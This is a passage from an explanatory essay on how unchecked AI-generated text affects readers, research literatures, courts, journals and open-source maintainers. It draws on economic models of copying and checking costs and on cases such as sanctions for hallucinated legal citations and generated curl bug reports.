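Copying can also spoil what people learn by comparing several sources. Kuhle imagines many papers on a question with two possible answers. Some authors work independently, and each is right with probability q. The others, who write a share s of the papers, copy their answer from the same AI, so they are either all right or all wrong. A reader asks for a summary, which gives the answer most papers support.

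If the AI is right, the majority is right too. If it is wrong, the only correct papers are the independent ones that got the answer right, which make up (1 − s)q of the total. They are a majority only if

$$(1-s)\,q > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

When independent authors are right 80 percent of the time (q = 0.8), the threshold is 37.5 percent. If the AI is wrong and 30 percent of papers are copied from it, 56 percent of all papers are still right, and so is the summary. If 40 percent are copied, only 48 percent are right, and the summary repeats the AI's error. The threshold drops to 17 percent when independent authors are right 60 percent of the time, and it never exceeds 50 percent.

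Above the threshold, the summary is right exactly as often as the AI is. A reader who consults thousands of papers then learns no more than one who asks the AI directly, even though up to 62.5 percent of the authors' papers may be independent work. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, crossing the threshold raises the summary's error rate abruptly from zero to 10 percent, and everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes.

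A small share of authors could produce most of the papers by copying, because copying is quick. In Kuhle's model, authors write more papers when each one takes less effort. If one author in ten copies and an independent paper takes ten times as much effort, the copiers write about 53 percent of the papers.

The exact threshold depends on several simplifying assumptions. One is that independent authors don't share errors with each other or with the AI. People trained on the same textbooks often do, which would lower the threshold. Other changes would raise it. If copiers adopt the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise work independently, the threshold at q = 0.8 doubles to 75 percent. If there are many possible wrong answers and independent authors' mistakes scatter among them, the correct answer only has to be more common than the AI's wrong answer, and the threshold is about 44 percent.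 Using different models would also raise the threshold, but models tend to share errors, which limits the benefit.

Majority rule is the most questionable assumption. When 40 percent of papers are copied, the papers split 88 to 12 if the AI is right and 52 to 48 if it is wrong. A reader who knew the values of q and s could infer from the narrow split that the AI was wrong and choose the minority answer. The independent work therefore still contains information that a simple majority count ignores. Real readers rarely know either value, though, and a narrow split could also mean that the question is hard. Kuhle's result is a warning about relying on majority counts, and nobody has yet shown that a real literature has crossed the threshold.

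### Whether a label restores the value

If copied papers were labeled, a summary could give them less weight. Kuhle's formula implies that, with q at 0.8 and 60 percent of papers copied, each copied paper must count less than 0.4 times as much as an independent one. If 90 percent are copied, each must count less than a fifteenth as much.

A label can also help an individual reader. Suppose the shop owner assumes that a suggested deduction comes from an experienced colleague and is 95 percent reliable, so she claims it unchecked. It actually comes from a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and claiming it unchecked is worth nothing on average. A label would correct her assumption and prompt her to pay the accountant for a check, which makes the suggestion worth 4 to her. If the sender had done an equally perfect check, it would be worth 8, because she wouldn't have to pay the accountant.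 Fourteen people in the Microsoft survey objected to senders leaving the checking to them, and one said that senders who write "please verify for accuracy" are "subcontracting the work to ME!"

Labels also lower trust in text that deserves it. In an experiment in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people gave health information an average trust score of 3.82 when it was labeled as coming from AI and 4.04 when it was labeled as coming from human professionals. The label affected trust regardless of the text's actual source. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. A plain "AI-generated" label makes readers more suspicious without helping them tell right claims from wrong ones.

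Labelling only some items can mislead people about the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning, even after someone explains the labelling policy to them. If only conscientious senders label their text, careless senders benefit because their unlabelled text seems more credible.

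The loss of trust also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. One worker quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) removes filler from generated reports and sometimes adds a grammatical error so colleagues will think a person wrote them. These edits make the reports look checked but don't make them more accurate.

Senders can make a label more useful by describing what they did. Suppose the market summary contains ten claims that take two minutes each to check. If the sender writes "I checked the six sales figures against the annual reports, but not the four launch dates," a reader who trusts the note has eight minutes of checking left instead of 20. Only 5 percent of the Microsoft respondents mentioned this kind of detail, while 12 percent wanted senders to say that they had used AI and how much. Martsinovich suggests asking before sending text that nobody has checked. The sender can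 mention a helpful chat with a model and offer to share the log, so that the recipient can decide whether it is worth the time.

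## How courts, journals and software projects handle unchecked text

Judges, journal editors and software maintainers usually can't ask every sender for a chat log. They receive text from strangers, have limited time to read it, and can do serious damage by acting on a false claim. An unchecked copy of a model's answer gives them nothing they couldn't have got from the model themselves. Because such copies take so little effort to send, reading them also takes time away from other people's work.

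### Why scarce reading time favours known names

The two cut-offs described earlier tell a single reader which papers to check. Kuhle also works out what happens to a whole research field when writing gets cheaper and reading doesn't. In this model, an author's reputation is the chance that one of their papers is right, and authors write more when writing takes less effort. Readers have a fixed amount of attention between them. When that is no longer enough to check everything, checking one paper means leaving another unchecked, so each check has a price, c. The price rises until readers want to check only as many papers as they have time for:

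$$\Phi(c) = \frac{A\,c_w}{\kappa}$$

A is the readers' total attention, κ is the attention that one check takes, and c$_w$ is the cost of writing. Φ(c) is the number of papers that authors between the two cut-offs, c/V and 1 − c/D, would write if c$_w$ were 1. Lowering c$_w$ lowers the right-hand side, so c must rise until fewer authors are between the cut-offs.

The table uses the values from Kuhle's illustration. A correct paper is worth 1 to a reader, and a wrong one does damage of 2. Reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and a paper is worth twice as much to its author if people use it. Readers start with just enough attention to check everything.

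| Cost of writing | Papers written | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1x | All | 100% |
| Half | 1.9x | 35% to 82% | 52% |
| One twentieth | 18x | 64% to 68% | 6% |

Readers check the same number of papers in every row. In the last row, they ignore an author who is right 60 percent of the time and trust one who is right 70 percent of the time, without checking either one's proofs or data. As the effort of writing a paper approaches zero, the cut-offs for ignoring and trusting authors meet at 67 percent. Readers then use every paper by an author above that level, and one in six of the papers they use is wrong, compared with none when they could check everything.

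Journals can also reject a paper without review, send it to referees, or accept it without review because they know the author. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 23 percent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only a Nobel laureate as author, compared with 48 percent when the same paper was anonymous and 65 percent when it listed only a junior co-author. This is evidence that referees rely on reputation, but the experiment dates from 2022 or earlier, so it is not evidence that AI has made them rely on it more.

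The model takes reputations as given, but in practice a newcomer usually earns one by having work checked, so a shortage of checking could keep careful newcomers out for good. On the other hand, AI might make little-known authors more accurate, which the model also leaves out.

The result would reverse if the effort of checking fell faster than the effort of writing. Starting from the middle row, suppose the effort of writing halves again, but a check takes only a quarter as much attention. Readers could then once again check every paper. Some checks are already getting easier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project builds for making this comparison.

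In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) doubts that better AI will be enough, because people can keep submitting work from weaker systems as long as journals and employers reward plausible papers. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would do this once, so that each reader no longer has to reconstruct the argument from prose. A working prototype exists, but authors would have to do the most work, and they currently gain little from making their papers easy to check.

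Most institutions have tried something more direct. They keep some text out, require senders to check it, or punish those who don't.

### Bans and limits on entry

Stack Overflow banned generated answers in December 2022, in an early attempt to protect the time of the experts who had to vet them. Under a ban, a moderator only has to decide whether a model wrote an answer, not whether the answer is right. The site first announced the ban as temporary, then made it a standing policy on all generative AI.

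Moderators can't reliably recognise generated text, which weakens a ban. Suppose models write 10 percent of answers, and moderators remove 80 percent of those but also 5 percent of the answers that people write. Then 36 percent of the removed answers are human work. In 2023, partly for this reason, the company told its volunteer moderators to stop removing answers on weak suspicion of AI use, and many of them went on strike. A ban also removes generated answers that someone has checked carefully. It makes most sense where few people check what they submit and where vetting a submission takes much longer than recognising a model's style.

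The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, chose a narrower limit. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. According to Ma, the stated reason was that generative AI had made papers without new research results fast and easy to write. The limit applies to a type of paper, so moderators don't have to guess who or what wrote it. Authors can still post new results without peer review, so the limit hurts only review articles and position papers.

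Kuhle objects that the requirement brings in whatever biases peer review has, and these could get worse if journals use AI as a referee. Suppose an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and a share r of those that disagree. In the earlier example of a majority summary, independent papers were right with probability q, and the summary repeated the AI's errors once copied papers passed a threshold. With AI review, that threshold falls to

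$$1 - \frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

With q at 80 percent, the tolerable share of copying drops from the earlier 37.5 percent to about 17 percent if the AI referee accepts half of the papers that disagree with it, and to zero if it accepts a quarter. If it accepts fewer, the summary repeats the AI's errors even if nobody copies from it, because the referee has rejected too many of the papers that could correct them. An unrefereed preprint server avoids this problem, which is why Kuhle recommends one. The calculation assumes that a good dissenting paper is no more likely to persuade the AI than a bad one, and a capable referee should do better.

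Existing filters let a lot through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, which is a poor result because invented references are among the easiest errors to test for. The invented references also gave extra credit to scholars who were already prominent. If readers judge authors partly by citations, this distorts the reputations they rely on when they have no time to check.

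### Required checking in court

Courts have mostly allowed lawyers to use AI but required a person to check the result. On 20 November 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. Lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). That person must also confirm that each decision supports the argument, according to the Russian legal news report *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (РАПСИ, 2026).

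If a filing breaks the rule, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document or dismiss the appeal. It can also fine the lawyer, the client or both, make them pay the other side's costs, and start disciplinary proceedings.

Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that the duty already existed but said the court kept seeing filings that breached it, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

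The objection is partly right, because the Tenth Circuit had punished a lawyer without the new rule. *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the court ordered her to pay the other side $1,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court relied on an existing ban on frivolous arguments. But a certificate tells people what to check before they file, and someone who signs one can't easily plead ignorance later. It may be most useful to people who have no lawyer. They account for most of the American cases involving hallucinated filings, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn that Willison quotes, and they are the least likely to know that the duty exists.

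The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules* page, so nobody can measure its results yet. Even then, a certificate will show only that someone claims to have checked. The lawyer in the earlier example needed about four hours to check 25 citations at ten minutes each, but could have signed without checking in seconds.

One judge's order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), is stricter. It requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI, and everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If they used AI, each of them must certify that a person checked the generated language for accuracy. This certification is more useful to the judge than the disclosure, since a filing can contain false citations whether or not a model wrote it. Connecticut's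 state judges require people to independently verify generated evidence as well as citations, and threaten to end the cases of those who ignore the rule, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

The City of Thornton (2026), in Colorado, tells people that its court may reject a filing if the court has to spend an inordinate amount of time working out the filing's basis. This rule protects the court's reading time by making the sender responsible for clarity. It could also hurt people without lawyers, whose filings may be confusing even when their complaint is sound.

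### Sanctions and the count of cases

The best-known early penalty came in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Other lawyers kept making the same mistake, though Willison recalls assuming that the publicity would stop them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had found 116 cases around the world by May 2025. His database had 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

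Some recent penalties have been much heavier than a small fine. The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months after they admitted that they hadn't checked the citations in briefs that unlicensed people wrote for them (Law360, *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*). In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over false citations in three filings (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

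Small fines probably won't make a lawyer check her citations if money is her only concern. Suppose checking takes four hours and her time is worth $300 an hour, so skipping it saves her $1,200. If there is a 10 percent chance that the filing contains an invented case and someone catches it, the penalty has to exceed $12,000 before skipping the check loses her money on average. If better models cut that chance to 1 percent, the penalty has to exceed $120,000. A suspension, or the loss of clients after a public rebuke, could easily cost her that much, but a $1,000 fine is far too small.

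Penalties can fall on the company that runs the model as well as on the person who passes the text on. Willison links to an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders about a German ruling that holds Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries. They argue that a company would be liable for a human writer's summaries, so excusing it when a model writes them would reward it for replacing the writer. Liability gives the company a reason to reduce errors before they reach anyone. It helps a lawyer's client less, because the client still needs somebody to check the cited cases before the hearing.

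The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though Charlotin may still find more. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, since Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford study found the newest models hardly ever invent references. Because better models could explain the decline, it is weak evidence that sanctions work.

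These figures can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't include invented cases that nobody noticed, or filings that lawyers drafted with AI and checked properly. The 376 cases in the third quarter would be almost 4 percent of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but less than 0.04 percent of a million.

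The number of such filings is unknown but probably large. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If use has grown that fast while cases have fallen, detected errors per filing have fallen even faster than the number of cases. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Some errors go uncaught at first. Willison describes a trial judge who issued an order based on invented cases, which was discovered only on appeal. As models stop inventing cases, the remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. The decisions he cited were real, so he deleted the quotation marks and left his inaccurate account of the decisions in place. A tool that only tests whether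 a case exists would have passed every citation. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

### Bug reports to the curl project

Software projects face a similar problem with security reports. Volunteers maintain much of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws. In early 2024 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began complaining about generated reports that described convincing but imaginary flaws. Fewer than one in 20 security reports in 2025 identified a real vulnerability, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

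A reward for reporting software flaws attracts unchecked reports because the sender risks almost nothing. If a genuine flaw earns $1,000 and a generated report has a 2 percent chance of describing one, the sender earns $20 per report on average for a few minutes' work. But the project loses three hours if three maintainers each spend an hour on the report. Ending the reward removes the sender's financial incentive without banning AI or requiring anyone to detect it, but it also removes a reason for skilled people to look for flaws.

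Curl had a much better experience with filtered reports. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI-assisted tools. The list led to dozens of fixes, and Stenberg praised the findings highly. Most were small bugs rather than security flaws, so the result isn't directly comparable with the one-in-20 figure. Still, the maintainers welcomed AI-assisted findings when someone who understood the code had chosen the tools and vouched for the results.

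Maintainers can save many hours if senders filter generated reports first. Suppose 100 reports include five real flaws and maintainers spend three hours on each report. That takes 300 hours, or 60 per real flaw. If a skilled sender first discards 90 percent of the false reports and mistakenly discards 10 percent of the real ones, 14 reports remain. The maintainers then spend 42 hours, or about nine per real flaw they find, but miss one real flaw in ten.

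Better models have since changed the problem. By April 2026 Stenberg was describing fewer worthless reports, but so many good ones that they took up hours of his day. In Kuhle's terms, the reports had become more reliable, but the maintainers had no more attention to give them. The extra reports are valuable, unlike those about imaginary flaws, but somebody still has to confirm and fix each problem. Companies have the same difficulty when their programmers produce more code than their colleagues can review.

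### False references in paid work

Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to the Australian government on 4 July 2025 and replaced it on 26 September. The firm admitted that it had used generative AI to help produce the report, and it gave the government a partial refund.

In the correction note, which Willison reproduces, Deloitte said it had corrected citations, reference list entries and errors in its summary of a court case, and that the changes in no way affected the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true if the findings rested on other evidence, but a reader who had relied on the false references to judge the report would still have been misled about how well supported it was. The false references are also a sign that nobody had opened every source, which is a reason to check the report's other claims more closely.

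*The New York Times* was more open about the cause of an error in May 2026 than Deloitte, whose note lists the corrections but doesn't mention AI. The newspaper had printed an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as if it were a quotation from him. In a note, the editors explained what had happened and said that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. Readers who know which step failed can judge what else might be wrong.

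Eight months after the Deloitte refund, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* that another large firm had made the same kind of error. These two cases are weak evidence of how many other reports the firms checked properly. But a check that would have caught the invented references costs little compared with the fee. Opening 200 references at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. Even at A$500 an hour, that comes to roughly A$8,300, or 2 percent of what the Australian government paid.
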